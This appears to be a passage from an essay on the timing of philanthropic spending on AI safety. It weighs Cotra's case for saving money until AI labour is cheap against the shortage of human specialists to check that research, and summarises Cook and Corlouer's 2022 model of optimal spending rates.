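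A donor might be able to buy more research by waiting. Suppose a year of research costs $150,000 in salary, plus $30,000 for a specialist who spends a tenth of a year checking it. A donor with $1 million can buy 5.6 years of research now. After three years at 5 per cent interest, the donor has $1.16 million. If AI can then do a year's research for $5,000 and checking still costs $30,000, the money buys 33 years of research, about six times as much. Saving is then the better choice unless there is more than about an 83 per cent chance that the research will come too late to matter.

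But checking 33 years of research takes 3.3 years of specialists' time, while checking the original 5.6 years takes about seven months. If the field has no more specialists than before, the donor gets 5.6 years of checked research and has a lot of money left unspent. The gain from waiting therefore depends on training more people to set questions and judge answers, which takes years and has to start before the AI labour arrives.

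Cotra wanted funders to spend now on work that takes a long time or that AI will be relatively bad at, such as building stockpiles of protective equipment and making the idea of an international agreement familiar. She also wanted them to buy AI labour for any task as soon as AI became useful for it. Even very capable AI might not solve deep theoretical problems quickly. If a solution takes four insights, each of which depends on the one before, a hundred copies of a model still have to find them in order.

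### A model of when to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate how fast funders should spend. Their model has a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion, and wants to maximise the probability that AGI goes well. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over how AI develops, and savings. Research and influence together make the world more prepared.

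The model assumes that the probability of success follows an S-curve as preparation increases. Extra preparation helps little when the world is very unprepared or already well prepared, and much more in between. For each year, the model multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the probability of success if it does, and adds up the results. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2028 or 2035. Money spent on research in 2027 could help in both cases, while money saved until 2030 can help only if AGI arrives in 2035.

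In the model, savings grow by 20 per cent a year at first and 8.5 per cent after ten years, because the movement was gaining donors as well as earning interest. Each extra dollar spent in a given year achieves less than the one before, which is a reason to spread spending out. The reasons to spend sooner are that influence becomes more expensive as other people compete for it and that some other disaster might make the work pointless.

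With these assumptions, Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent in some cases. They estimated that funders were actually spending no more than 3 per cent. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2030, the best rate was about 25 to 35 per cent, and was highest when making AGI safe was hard. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2050, the best rate was roughly 5 to 15 per cent. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent a year, the best schedule raised the probability of success by 2 to 39 per cent in relative terms.

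They also modelled a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before AGI arrives that lets the funder spend the remaining money at once. This is similar to Cotra's crunch time. A warning that allowed the funder to spend 10 per cent of the money over six months improved the result by 36 per cent. It also raised the best rate of spending before the warning. So expecting a useful last-minute opportunity does not by itself justify saving nearly all the money for it.

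The results are sensitive to guesses, and Cook and Corlouer encouraged readers to enter their own. Saving did better in some cases, such as when success was unlikely now but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation. More importantly for Cotra's proposal, the model bases the price of research on how much research already exists, not on how good AI systems have become. If the price of AI labour fell thirtyfold, the case for saving would be stronger than in the model, provided that enough people could check the work.

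Cook and Corlouer also published their model in October 2022, less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. The model assumed that the money available would grow steadily and left out the risk of losing a large part of it. The OpenAI Foundation's shares and the pledges from Anthropic's founders now point towards far more money in a few years, which is a reason for today's donors to spend sooner. If tens of billions of dollars are available when AI labour is cheap, another million saved from 2026 will add very little, but a million spent now could train some of the people who will have to decide what to ask AI to do and judge whether its answers are good.
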